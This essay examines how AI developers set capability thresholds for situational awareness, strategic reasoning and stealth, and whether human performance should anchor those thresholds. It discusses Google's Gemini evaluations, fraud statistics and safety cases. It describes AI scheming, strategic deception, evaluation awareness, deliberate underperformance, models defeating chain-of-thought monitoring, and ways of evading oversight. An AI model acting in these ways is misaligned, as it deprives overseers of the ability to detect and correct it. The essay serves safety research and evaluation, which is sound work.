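# Human performance as a reference point for AI self-knowledge and strategic-reasoning thresholds

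## What it means to set an AI threshold by human performance

In AI safety, a threshold is a level of capability at which a safety conclusion or a required precaution changes. A developer can argue that a system below the threshold is too weak to cause a particular harm. Once a system passes the threshold, the developer needs another reason for confidence, such as closer monitoring or tighter limits on what the system may do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three leading AI developers, each publish a set of rules based on such thresholds.

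Many of the thresholds concern help with weapons or hacking. Others concern the system's own conduct: how much it can find out about its situation, how well it plans around people, and whether it can hide what it is doing. People do all of these things too, some of them very well, so human performance is a natural reference point for setting these thresholds. A developer might argue that a system hides things less well than a person does and therefore cannot get past the people watching it. Whether that argument holds depends on which people the developer compares the system with and how the human score supports the conclusion.

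### Scheming and what it takes

The main worry behind these levels is scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer or user did not intend. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which assesses severe risks from that model, similarly defines it in a footnote as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned objectives". A system that openly pursues a bad aim is also a problem, but people can see it and correct it.

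Suppose a company maintains its code with an AI agent, a model that uses software tools as well as answering questions. Suppose also that training has left the agent with an aim its developer would reject. What would the agent need in order to act on that aim and get away with it?

An AI agent first needs to know what it has permission to change, who reads its work, whether it is running in a test, and how good it is at the task. Some of these facts are self-knowledge, which is accurate information about one's own nature, abilities, states and likely behaviour. Situational awareness is the ability to learn and use relevant facts about oneself and one's circumstances. An agent that overrates its skill will attempt something it cannot finish, and will probably leave evidence of the attempt.

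A schemer also needs strategic reasoning, which means choosing actions based on what other agents know, want and will do. The agents that matter most to a schemer are its overseers. An overseer is a person, process or automated system that checks what an agent does, such as a colleague who reviews code or a program that scans logs. A schemer also needs concealment, which means keeping an aim or action from the notice of someone who would object. Google calls this ability stealth and defines it a little more narrowly, as the ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms.

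The abilities depend on one another. An agent can hide from a check it does not know about only by luck, and knowing about the check helps only if the agent can predict how the checker will react. Google groups the abilities under "instrumental reasoning", which roughly means working out how to achieve a goal. In its definitions, instrumental reasoning gives a model situational awareness and stealth. Strategic reasoning is the part of instrumental reasoning that deals with other minds.

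Calling these abilities prerequisites means that scheming fails without them, not that a system with them will scheme. Google makes the claim only about severe harm, which it expects a misaligned model to cause by sabotaging code, research or decisions. A model that lacks the abilities can still try to scheme. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts agreed that such behaviour could occur in real use, though rarely. They still judged severe harm very unlikely, because the model was "insufficiently capable of stealth and situational awareness".

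The prerequisite claim therefore matters in deciding whether to release a model. Google had evidence of a bad tendency and set it aside because it judged that the model lacked the skill to do much with it. That reasoning is sound only if the tests bring out the model's full ability, and concealment is hard to test this way because a model that was good at it might also hide its skill. Developers take this possibility seriously. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers a much newer model, includes a subsection headed "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its part on chemical and biological risks. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested.

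### Three jobs for a human score

A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same test the AI system takes, or on a matched one. The reference population is the group those people represent, such as software engineers or all adults. Developers can use a baseline in quite different ways, and people often mix these uses up when they argue about "human-level" AI.

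The most modest use of human performance is to show that a test can be done. If every model fails a task, the task may be hard, or it may have a bug, a missing file or no solution. One person completing it shows that it is possible. It hardly matters who the person is or whether they are typical, because nobody will draw conclusions about people in general from the result.

A human score can also help readers interpret a model's score, which means little on its own. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model cut the running time of a script for fine-tuning a language model from 300 seconds to 47. The human reference solution took 94 seconds, so the model's version ran in half the time. Here the choice of human does matter, because a better engineer might have reached 60 seconds, and the same result would then look less impressive.

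That script comes from RE-Bench, a collection of seven machine-learning research tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. Google uses five of them, leaving out two that need internet access, and scales the scores against a human-written solution. For Gemini 3 Pro, it ran each task 24 times for two hours each, drew samples of sixteen runs and took the best score in each sample, to imitate a time budget of 32 hours. On one task Google took the average instead, because the model cannot see its own scores there and so could not pick its best attempt. On this human-normalised scale, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in Deep Think mode, averaged 1.27.

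Both models at least matched the human score, but Google concluded that they remained below its alert threshold, an early-warning line set slightly below the capability level that really worries it. The Gemini 3 Pro report describes that model's score as "substantially below" the threshold. These results are consistent because the human solution is a reference for interpreting scores, and the alert threshold is set somewhere above it. RE-Bench also covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so Google treats a low score as reassuring but doesn't treat a high one as proof of danger.

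The remaining use of human performance is to set the pass mark. A developer declares that the safety conclusion changes once a system performs as well as a stated group of people. Only this use makes a threshold human-anchored, because it places the threshold at a point in the distribution of human scores, such as the median or the 90th percentile. If the same people scored higher when measured again, the threshold would move. When human performance serves as a feasibility check or a scale, new human data would change how people read the test but not the threshold.

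Some comparisons with people fit none of these categories. To measure how well Gemini 3 Pro manipulates people, Google recruited 610 participants, had some of them talk to a chatbot, and gave the others flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. The flashcard readers are a human baseline of a sort, but their results measure the effect of flashcards, and the study didn't measure how persuasive a person is.

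### Where Google's levels come from

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets two tiers of capability thresholds for the company's models. Critical Capability Levels mark the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Tracked Capability Levels, new in this version, mark a lower point, at which the harm could be significant but not severe. To set a critical level, Google traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of capabilities that would be enough to cause it.

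The level for stealth and situational awareness is a tracked level, which a model reaches when its instrumental reasoning gives it enough of both abilities that, without additional safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The test is whether the model could get around basic oversight to a dangerous extent, not whether it hides things as well as an average employee or an expert. This makes the threshold requirement-anchored, meaning that it is set at whatever a harmful plan needs to succeed against given overseers. If the overseers improve, the threshold rises, even when people's ability to hide things stays the same.

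The definition leaves a good deal to judgement, including what counts as "basic" oversight and how much loss of control is significant. The words "cannot rule out" put the burden of proof on the developer, which must treat the level as reached if it is unsure. Once the level is reached, Google must periodically assess the remaining risk, both from its own high-risk internal uses of the model and from public release, and must add safeguards if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable. One safeguard it mentions is monitoring the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces on the way to an answer.

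Before April 2026, under version 3.0 of the framework, Google had an almost identically worded level called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. Google described that part of the framework as exploratory and attached no explicit rule for accepting or refusing the risk. Version 3.0 also had a Level 2, for models able to undermine control even when someone was monitoring their outputs, and neither level included a human score.

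Human performance does appear, though, in Google's threat model, its account of how harm would come about. According to the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google thinks a model would need "basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth" to cause severe harm through sabotage. The stealth requirement is set near the top of the human range, whereas the formal level in the same report doesn't refer to human performance.

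The formal level and the human comparison are consistent if the comparison is read as an estimate. The formal level is set at whatever would defeat the oversight, and Google's researchers judged that, for the sabotage they had in mind, this would take about as much stealth as the best people have. That estimate could be wrong without the level being wrong, because the stealth required depends on how good the oversight is. A mediocre deceiver might be enough to defeat weak oversight, while even the best might fail if the oversight is very good. If Google had written "top human-level stealth" into the formal level, an error in the estimate would have set the level in the wrong place.

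The estimate has separate parts for stealth and situational awareness, so a single "human-level" standard for scheming would misstate it. If "human-level" means the level of an ordinary person, the standard would set the stealth threshold too low. It would also quite possibly set the situational awareness threshold too high, because on Google's account a system could have enough situational awareness with only a patchy, rudimentary grasp of its own circumstances.

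The framework does have a human pass mark for automated research. A model reaches ML R&D automation level 1 when it could take over all the work of "any team" of Google researchers whose job is to make AI more capable, at roughly comparable all-inclusive cost. The reference population is unusually specific, since the model is compared with teams at one company rather than with typical programmers or AI researchers, and it is compared on cost as well as ability. This is still much less exact than a percentile, because nobody has to have measured the teams, and "any team" could mean either one team somewhere in the company or whichever team one picks, including the strongest, which would be a much higher bar.

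Why a human mark here and none for stealth? Google does not put the two side by side and explain, but the hazards differ in a way that would account for it. The danger in automated research is that AI progress stops depending on the supply of human researchers, and it stops depending on them at about the point where a system can do their work for the same money. The human level and the dangerous level nearly coincide. A model that deceives its overseers is in a different position: it has to beat them, and how well some other human would do at beating them is at best indirect evidence of whether it can. (There is a separate argument for a human mark, from the experience that companies already have in managing employees who might deceive them.)

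Even for research, Google considers more than test scores. Its framework also allows it to use its own rate of progress, because Google reasons that no outside group is likely to work much harder than it does at automating AI research. According to the headings of the Argon report, there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development as of October 2026, but some parts of the work were "getting automated" while humans remained involved.

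### What the Gemini models scored

That October report also marks a change on stealth. Google's summary, which the blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes at length, is that the company "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" several thresholds, and the stealth and situational awareness level is among them. The wording carries three hedges. Google is describing the model without its safeguards; it says "approaching", which is short of "reached"; and it is reporting a failure to exclude something, which is weaker than finding it. Still, Google had not said as much about Argon's predecessors. (It has already replaced Argon with a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.)

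According to thezvi's reading of the same report, Argon shows much more evaluation awareness than earlier models and can often defeat monitoring of its chain of thought when it has a motive to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. He also complains that he often could not tell what the reported scores meant. Using a human baseline as a scale would solve that problem without making it the pass mark.

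In February 2026, Google found Gemini 3.1 Pro about as good at stealth as Gemini 3 Pro and better at situational awareness. It succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness tests that no previous model had solved consistently. One of these tests sets a task that requires a longer output than the model's settings allow, so the model has to detect the limit before it can finish. Its results on the other tests were inconsistent, and Google classified it as below the alert threshold.

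In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro passed 3 of 11 situational awareness tests and 1 of 4 stealth tests. (Google's report mentions five stealth tests in one place and four in another, but gives the result out of four.) Google ran the tests on a slightly earlier version of the model. It had 50 attempts at the tests and software that helped it plan and reflect. It did not consistently beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in many cases it scored lower. Google concluded that the model lacked the necessary competence on both sets of tests.

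Those two fractions, 27% and 25%, are weak evidence that the model was equally good at both things, because the two sets may not be equally hard. They are better read as parts of a capability profile, the pattern of an agent's strengths and weaknesses across separate abilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro's profile was uneven even within situational awareness, with near-perfect results on some tests and unreliable results on others, a difference that an average over the set would hide.

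We can't tell from Gemini 3 Pro's result of "1 of 4" how close it was to "top human-level stealth" unless we also know how many of the four the most skilled people would pass, and Google's results table doesn't include that figure. If the best human deceivers would pass all four, Gemini 3 Pro was far short of the ability that Google thinks severe harm requires. If they would pass only one or two, it was close.

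## The case for using human performance as the threshold

Companies and governments have always had to trust people who might betray them. A payroll clerk knows how the auditors check the payroll, and a systems administrator knows what goes into the logs. Some of these people steal or do damage, but most organisations survive it. If an AI system takes over a similar job under similar supervision, it would presumably have to be very good at deception by human standards to do much more harm than the people who held the job before it. This is the best argument for basing a concealment threshold on human performance. It would justify setting the threshold near the top of the human range, where Google's threat model puts it.

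### The argument from human employees

In steps, the argument runs:

1. Organisations have long employed people who have access to valuable things, know the rules and might break them.
2. The organisations' checks keep most people who try from causing severe harm. Only those who are best at concealment get through.
3. The AI system works under checks that are at least as good.
4. The AI system resembles human employees in the ways that make those checks work.
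5. So the AI system cannot cause severe harm by deceit unless it conceals its actions as well as the most capable people do.

The claim that checks stop most people who try is empirical and can be tested against organisations' records of employees who stole from them. No record of human conduct can establish that an AI system resembles an employee, because that is an analogy. Whether the checks are equally good depends on each developer's arrangements, which an outside auditor could inspect.

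The argument can only reassure: matching the best human deceivers would not show that a system is dangerous.

The right threshold depends on what share of people the checks stop. Suppose the checks stop everyone below some level of skill at concealment and nobody above it. If they stop 99 of every 100 people who try to get past them, that level is the 99th percentile of those people, and "top human-level" is a fair description. If they stop only a third, the level is the 33rd percentile, and a below-average deceiver could get past.

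### What happens when employees steal

Occupational fraud, in which people enrich themselves by deliberately misusing their employer's resources, is a good test because investigators have documented it for thirty years. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), which has more than 95,000 members, surveys examiners about cases they have worked on. Its latest report, *Occupational Fraud 2026*, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

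The typical fraud lasted twelve months before anyone detected it. A third of the frauds were detected within six months, and their median loss was $40,000. The 5% that ran for more than five years had a median loss of $1,115,000. Across all cases, the median loss was $104,000 and the average was $1,457,000, fourteen times as much, because a minority of very large frauds raises the average. One case in five cost a million dollars or more.

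In 89% of cases the fraudster took some step to hide the fraud, most often forging paper documents (39%) or altering them (33%). Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, more than any other source, and employees supplied more than half of the tips. Internal audit found 15% and management review 13%, while automated monitoring of transactions and data found only 3%. The frauds that automated monitoring found had lasted a median of seven months, compared with 24 months for those that organisations learned of from the police.

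This result only partly supports the argument from employees. Most of the thefts were small enough for an organisation to absorb, which is roughly what the argument needs. But "stopped" overstates what the checks did to someone who had been stealing for a year. Late detection is good enough when harm builds up slowly, as it does in these thefts, for which ACFE gives a typical rate of $9,400 a month. It doesn't prevent harm done in a single step, such as the sabotage of one important decision.

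The figures also give no direct support to the idea that skill at concealment decides who does the most harm. ACFE did not measure skill. It recorded the fraudsters' rank and how many of them worked together, and both go with much larger losses:

| Who committed the fraud | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | $475,000 | 23 months |
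| One person | $55,000 | 12 months |
| Two people | $125,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more people | $324,000 | 12 months |

Executives control more money than clerks, and fewer people check what they do with it. That is a simpler explanation than executives being better deceivers, though they may be. ACFE attributes more than half of the frauds to missing internal controls or to someone overriding existing ones, and a missing control takes little skill to exploit. So a developer who relies on this argument has to keep the system's access and authority down to roughly an ordinary employee's, as well as measure how well the system hides things.

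### The frauds nobody found

The ACFE survey includes only frauds that somebody caught. ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest occupational fraud they had investigated since January 2024, according to the method note on its web page for the study, *Report to the Nations* (2026). The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who committed the fraud. ACFE could use 2,402 of the 10,276 responses.

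Nobody can calculate a detection rate from a sample that contains only detected frauds. The twelve-month median also leaves out any frauds that are still running, so the records make the checks look better at catching people than they are. The missing fraudsters probably include the most skilled, whose ability is supposed to set the threshold.

Security specialists know this problem well. In *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), Paul Martin, a former head of Britain's protective security agency, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, apply the study of human insiders to AI. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They warn that the best insiders may never be found, and that organisations tend to mistake an absence of evidence for evidence that nothing is wrong.

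Two other gaps in the survey bias it in the opposite direction. Examiners described their largest case, so the losses are bigger than those of an ordinary fraud. The survey also omits people whom the checks deterred and thefts that failed at the first attempt. If checks work mainly by deterring people, a record of completed frauds will understate their value. The argument from employees requires knowing both how many people the checks deter and how many they miss, and the survey provides neither figure.

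*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the second number for one kind of fraud, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. About a fifth of large public companies in the United States used Andersen in 2001. After the Enron scandal, they all had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers examined their accounts unusually closely, which exposed frauds that would normally have stayed hidden.

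Let p be the share of companies committing fraud and d the chance that a fraud comes to light in normal times. Outsiders see only the product, p × d. Among Andersen's former clients, the chance of exposure rose to some higher value, D, so outsiders saw p × D. Dividing the first product by the second gives d/D, and since D can't be more than 1, the true detection rate d can't be more than this ratio. The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies beforehand. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures of fraud and found no sign that Andersen's clients were more fraudulent.

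Dyck and colleagues estimate the ratio at about one third, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. This implies that about two in three corporate frauds go undetected in normal times, and quite possibly more, because the scrutiny after Enron must have missed some. They conclude that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

If those checks sorted people purely by skill, the bar for getting past them would be only around the 33rd percentile of the people who try. This figure shouldn't be applied directly to an AI laboratory, because the frauds were alleged (nearly all such cases settle before a verdict), they mostly concern what companies told their investors, and the data are more than twenty years old. An undetected fraud also isn't necessarily a severe one. But the estimate does show that a developer can't simply assume that most people who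 try get caught. The case can still rest on a weaker premise, that checks combined with limited access keep most insiders from doing ruinous harm.

### How far an AI system resembles an employee

Martin and Mercer think much of the comparison between human insiders and AI systems holds. They point out that their definition of an insider still works with "entity" in place of "person". Most known human insiders turned bad after joining, and an AI system might also change after deployment, because of new data or because someone has altered its instructions. Employees also tend to collect access rights as they move between jobs, and an AI agent could do the same by persuading a manager that it needs them to finish its work.

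The checks themselves transfer less well. Before hiring, an employer can look at an applicant's identity papers, criminal record and debts, but Martin and Mercer find no direct equivalent of these for an AI system. After hiring, colleagues can notice warning signs. ACFE found that 84% of fraudsters displayed at least one behavioural warning sign, and its press release, *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026), gives financial troubles and living beyond one's means as examples. An AI agent has no personal finances, so it would show neither of these signs. It may also have few human colleagues close enough to its work to send in a tip, which is the check that catches the most people.

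Punishment is another difference. Employers dismissed 68% of the fraudsters in the ACFE study and referred 54% of the cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals ended in a conviction. The prospect of losing a job or going to prison presumably keeps many other employees honest. Martin and Mercer say it is unclear whether an AI system could meaningfully be held accountable.

To have "equally good checks", a developer has to replace the missing ones with others, including some that no employer has. Martin and Mercer observe that language models are endlessly patient and that automated tests run very quickly, so a developer can examine a model far more often than any employee would tolerate. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that auditing, monitoring and the rule of "least privilege" (giving each user only the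 access the job requires) all carry over to AI. Their optimism depends on AI systems not becoming much more capable than people assisted by AI. That condition does little to weaken the argument from employees, which applies only to systems that fall short of the best people anyway.

Human insiders don't always act alone, however. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares guidance on insider risk from Britain's National Protective Security Authority with a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The safety case, for a developer called RobotCorp, assumes that the AI is misaligned and relies on monitoring and controls to catch what it does. The comparison showed that the case doesn't consider an AI that influences employees for the worse or one that lets an outsider into the company's systems.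 An AI system with a human accomplice might need much less skill at concealment than one working alone, so testing the system by itself could wrongly place it below the threshold.

Economists make a bolder version of the argument that doesn't depend on how closely an AI system resembles a clerk. When one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) to act on its behalf and can't see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can extract something extra, which economists call an agency rent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) treats this economic theory and the common law of agency as robust frameworks for many of the problems AI agents raise.

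In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Robin Hanson argues that economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy information about results and coordination among agents. They have not found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet still predict modest losses. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing someone to run the kingdom would do better by picking a stupider adviser. He thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different has to show why.

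Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson argue in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* that existing principal-agent models describe other situations, that their results are sensitive to the assumptions, and that most of them assume somebody can enforce the contract. The models also estimate how much an agent can extract but don't cover what it later does with the proceeds. Hanson replied in the comments that people could make the same complaint about assumptions against any theory in any field.

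Carlier and Davidson have the stronger case on sabotage, because a contract restrains an agent only if somebody can still enforce it after the agent has misbehaved, and people fear that a scheming AI would undermine that ability, among other things. Even if Hanson is right, his argument counts against a human-anchored threshold, because if perfectly rational agents cause only modest losses, no level of skill changes the safety conclusion and the top of the human range has no special importance.

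### Practical reasons for a human anchor

Even someone who doubts the analogy might want a human anchor because it makes results easier to understand. A minister learns almost nothing from a model's raw test score alone. If she hears that the model hides its actions about as well as an experienced embezzler, she can ask sensible questions about how her department deals with embezzlers. She may also assume that the model has a person's other abilities and limits, when it may share few of them. Ease of understanding is as good a reason for reporting human scores alongside the model's as it is for using them as the threshold.

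Human scores are also stable. A threshold defined by "the best current model" would move every few months, because models improve faster than people do. The fraud records give some indirect support for this stability. Tips have been the most common means of detection in every ACFE report since 1996, and the median duration of a fraud has been twelve months in each of the last three reports. But corruption rose from 10% of cases in 1996 to 45% in 2026, although part of that rise may come from the sample, which had no cases from outside the United States until 2010.

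A larger worry is that people now have AI to help them. Martin and Mercer point out that an AI system could advise a human insider on how to avoid detection. The main attraction of a human baseline is that it stays fixed, but this holds only if the human subjects work without AI. If researchers let them use such tools, the baseline will rise with every new model.

The remaining advantage is that researchers can measure people now, without waiting for a series of AI disasters to learn how much skill it takes to cause one. Martin and Mercer contrast more than a century of research on human behaviour with the lack of comparable knowledge about the psychology of AI systems. However, they call the evidence on insiders flimsy and say that practitioners still struggle to find reliable early signs of trouble. Laboratory studies of lying come closer than fraud records to measuring the skill itself.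 A developer can learn from them how well people conceal things, but not how much concealment a real organisation's checks would let through.

### Why there is no matching bar for self-knowledge

The argument from employees works for concealment, as far as it works at all, because employees differ in how well they conceal things and some get caught, so an investigator can compare them. Employees differ little in self-knowledge. Practically every fraudster in the ACFE files, like their honest colleagues, knew that they had an employer, roughly who checked their work, and that the money was real.

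Measuring how much of this knowledge a harmful plan needs would require comparing insiders who have it with insiders who lack it, but every employee has some. Martin and Mercer list understanding of the organisation and its security regime among the things that make insiders dangerous, along with trust, legitimate access and authority over others. This understanding varies somewhat, since newcomers have less of it. ACFE found a median loss of $50,000 for people with under a year's service and $200,000 for those with more than ten. But long service also brings trust and access, so these figures don't show how much of the difference comes from understanding.

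The records suggest that ordinary checks can work against people who know exactly where they are. They don't show how little knowledge would be enough. An AI agent that knew when a program scans its logs, and almost nothing else about itself, might know all its plan required. In that case, a threshold set at an average person's self-knowledge would be too high, as Google's threat model also implies.

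An AI system may also need facts that have no counterpart in a job. For example, an employee never has to work out whether the whole office is a temporary test. Developers can gain some safety from a model not knowing whether it is in a test. Employers could never gain safety from their staff in this way, so the history of employment can't be used to estimate how valuable that ignorance is.

The case for a human threshold is less clear for strategic reasoning. Some employees predict what an auditor will look at better than others, so a human threshold makes sense in principle, but this ability is hard to separate from concealment, access and luck in fraud records. A developer who uses the argument from employees should therefore assume that the system knows its situation as well as an employee would, and base the argument on the system's poor ability to conceal things.

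## The case for setting thresholds by the task and its overseers

In the argument from human employees, the right percentile for a concealment threshold depends on how good the organisation's checks are. But then a developer can skip the percentile and set the threshold directly from the checks, which is the requirement-anchored approach.

Under a rival approach, the developer also drops the human pass mark but sets no other fixed one. It publishes human scores only to help readers understand a model's results. It judges the danger from how fast models are improving and how experts interpret the evidence.

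### Working backwards from the harm

Most support for setting thresholds by the task and its overseers comes from people who write about safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to "a given context". Context matters because a system that is safe in one company may be unsafe in another with weaker checks.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers test capabilities because capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk, and that a risk threshold can help set the capability threshold. A developer would first decide how much risk it can tolerate, then work out how capable a system must be to exceed that level of risk.

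*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* contains a partly worked example of a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. The company defines unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, and wants the chance of the agent causing such harm over three months to be below 1 in 10,000. It allots half of that risk to harms that involve human malice and splits the rest equally between the agent's mistakes and its scheming, which leaves 1 in 40,000 for scheming.

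Next, RobotCorp assumes an adversary that writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, can read the whole codebase and knows how the review process works. This agent can spread one attack over any number of separate changes, but it can't alter the systems that test the code. RobotCorp's required detection rate is the share of the agent's harmful changes that its people and tools must catch to stay within the allowance. The calculation doesn't use the share of humans who could hide a harmful change equally well.

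The example is unfinished, since it doesn't derive the figure of 1 in 10,000 or give a detection rate, and most of the evidence for the oversight is still to come. It also assigns the whole 1 in 40,000 to harm through the robots' code, leaving nothing for harm that the agent does directly to the company's own systems. The order of the steps is still useful, because the example starts with the tolerable harm and the overseers and derives the required skill from them.

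### The same agent under different overseers

A simple model shows how much depends on the overseer. Let c be the agent's skill at concealment and o the overseer's skill at detection, measured on the same scale, with the median person's concealment at c = 0. Let the chance that a harmful action escapes notice be

1 / (1 + exp(−(c − o)))

The model is illustrative, and its numbers don't come from real reviewers. An agent at the human median escapes 12% of the time when o = 2 and 50% of the time when o = 0. Its skill and human percentile are the same in both cases, but the risk is about four times as high when o = 0.

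Suppose the developer will tolerate a 5% chance of escape. Rearranging the formula puts the threshold at c = o + ln(0.05/0.95), or o − 2.94, so the threshold rises and falls one for one with the overseer's skill. If people's skill at concealment followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 (another convenient assumption), the matching human percentiles would be:

| Overseer's skill (o) | Chance that a median-skill agent escapes | Threshold (c) for a 5% chance of escape | Human percentile at that threshold |
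|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −2.94 | below the 1st |
| 2 | 12% | −0.94 | 17th |
| 3 | 5% | 0.06 | 52nd |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.06 | 98th |

Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of people, which is c = 1.28. Under the best overseer in the table, an agent at that threshold escapes only about 2% of the time, so the threshold is too strict and the developer may hold back a system that its overseers could handle. Under the worst overseer, an agent just below the threshold escapes 78% of the time, but the developer would still class it as too weak to be dangerous.

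The formula covers a single attempt. If ten copies of a median-skill agent each try once, independently and at the same time, the chance that at least one gets past the o = 2 overseer is 72%. But if one agent makes ten attempts in a row, and the overseer shuts the agent down the first time it notices anything, the chance of any success stays at 12%, because the first attempt has to work. So the threshold also depends on what the overseer does after catching an attempt. RobotCorp plans to suspend the agent and withdraw everything it has written since the last verified version.

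Safeguards unrelated to deception can also change the threshold. Suppose RobotCorp's agent is certain to make one attempt, and every attempt that escapes notice causes unacceptable harm. To keep the risk of that harm within 1 in 40,000, o must exceed c by 10.6. The RobotCorp case also includes physical limits on the robots. If these independently prevent harm from 99 of every 100 bad changes that escape notice, the necessary gap falls to 6.0, so the company can tolerate 4.6 points more skill at concealment. On the table's assumptions, that is more than the distance between the median person and the best in 100,000.

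### One overseer, several kinds of skill

Describing each side with a single number is a large simplification. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) set AI models against one another in four games in which one side tries to defeat the other's oversight. They rated the players with Elo, the chess rating system, which has the same mathematical form as the model above. (A gap of 2 in that model is about 350 Elo points.) Their results show how skill at each game changes as models become more generally capable. The results don't test whether real oversight follows the Elo formula, because the researchers used that formula to calculate the ratings.

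The pattern differed from game to game. In Mafia, where one player hides a secret role from five others, more capable models were better at hiding the role and improved even more at detecting it. In debates before a judge, more capable models were better judges but not better debaters. When one model hid a harmful flaw in a program for another to find, the hiders' ratings rose steeply with general ability, while the inspectors' ratings hardly changed.

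Engels and colleagues used these results to estimate how often oversight would succeed in a chain where a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. For a total gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden flaws and 9.4% for a simulated escape from a laboratory. The gap is the same in all four games, so a threshold based on general ability would be badly wrong for at least some of them.

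More capable models won more often with hidden flaws because more of their flaws worked, which is a matter of programming skill. They did not disguise their working flaws any better, so a test of concealment based on wins could mislead. People could often spot these flaws easily, but every player was an AI model, so the study doesn't show how a human reviewer would have done.

### When an agent needs little concealment

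Google's threat model puts the stealth that a harmful model would need at the top of the human range. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, conclude that Google has not established this. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on Google's argument, using a method from safety engineering. (Two of them, Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield, also worked on the RobotCorp case, so the two papers aren't independent.)

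They offer two counterexamples in which nobody was hiding anything and a single bad change passed through ordinary checks into a very powerful system. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

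These cases show that severe harm doesn't always require top human-level stealth, although Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion cutoff for severe harm. They don't show how easily a schemer could get the same result on purpose. Companies install enormous numbers of updates, and these two are famous because they went wrong. A schemer would need to know in advance which bad change the checks would miss. To set a threshold, a developer needs to know how often deliberately harmful changes get through, and can't estimate that from two accidents.

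The reviewers' other objection, which bears more directly on where to set the threshold, is that a deployment can supply some of what an agent needs to scheme. Prompts and stored memory may give the agent facts about its situation that it would otherwise have to discover. The surrounding software may let it carry out a plan through a series of file reads and small configuration changes, each innocuous on its own. In the simple model, this means that c is a property of the whole system, and a developer who tests only the bare model will underestimate it. The reviewers also note that the agent doesn't need stealth where effective monitoring is missing. They recommend that Google justify its thresholds afresh, using an explicit description of the system and realistic routes to harm, or else claim less.

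The reviewers also describe a harm that no concealment threshold would cover. An engineer gives a coding agent access to systems close to live services. The agent changes some settings and submits them with a plausible summary, the automated tests pass, and a code reviewer approves the change without seeing that it makes a failure more likely. A normal variation in traffic then brings down Google's cloud service for hospitals and airlines. The reviewers list only the ability to write and modify code as necessary, though stealth, persuasion and situational awareness would help.

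### Human scores as description only

The approach with no fixed mark is easier to find in developers' practice than in explicit arguments. Parts of it appear in Google's framework, even though Google defines its levels by requirement. To judge how near a model is to a critical level, Google may draw on test results, expert assessments and other information. If fast progress makes its safety margin look too small, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold. Google fully reassesses a new version of a model only if it is meaningfully more capable than the last version assessed and the difference could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

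One could make a reasonable case for relying on this kind of judgement alone. Nobody knows how much concealment a harmful plan needs, so a precise threshold would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. A developer can at least observe how one model differs from the next. Experts can also consider things that a scale of skill leaves out. For example, at the stealth and situational awareness level, Google can accept the risk if it judges that a model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies that would make its skill matter.

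A developer can infer from a trend that its next model will probably hide things better, but not how much better would be dangerous. Trends based on only a few tests can also be erratic. Gemini 3 Pro's results were often worse than its predecessor's, and anyone extrapolating from them would have missed Gemini 3.1 Pro's gains in situational awareness.

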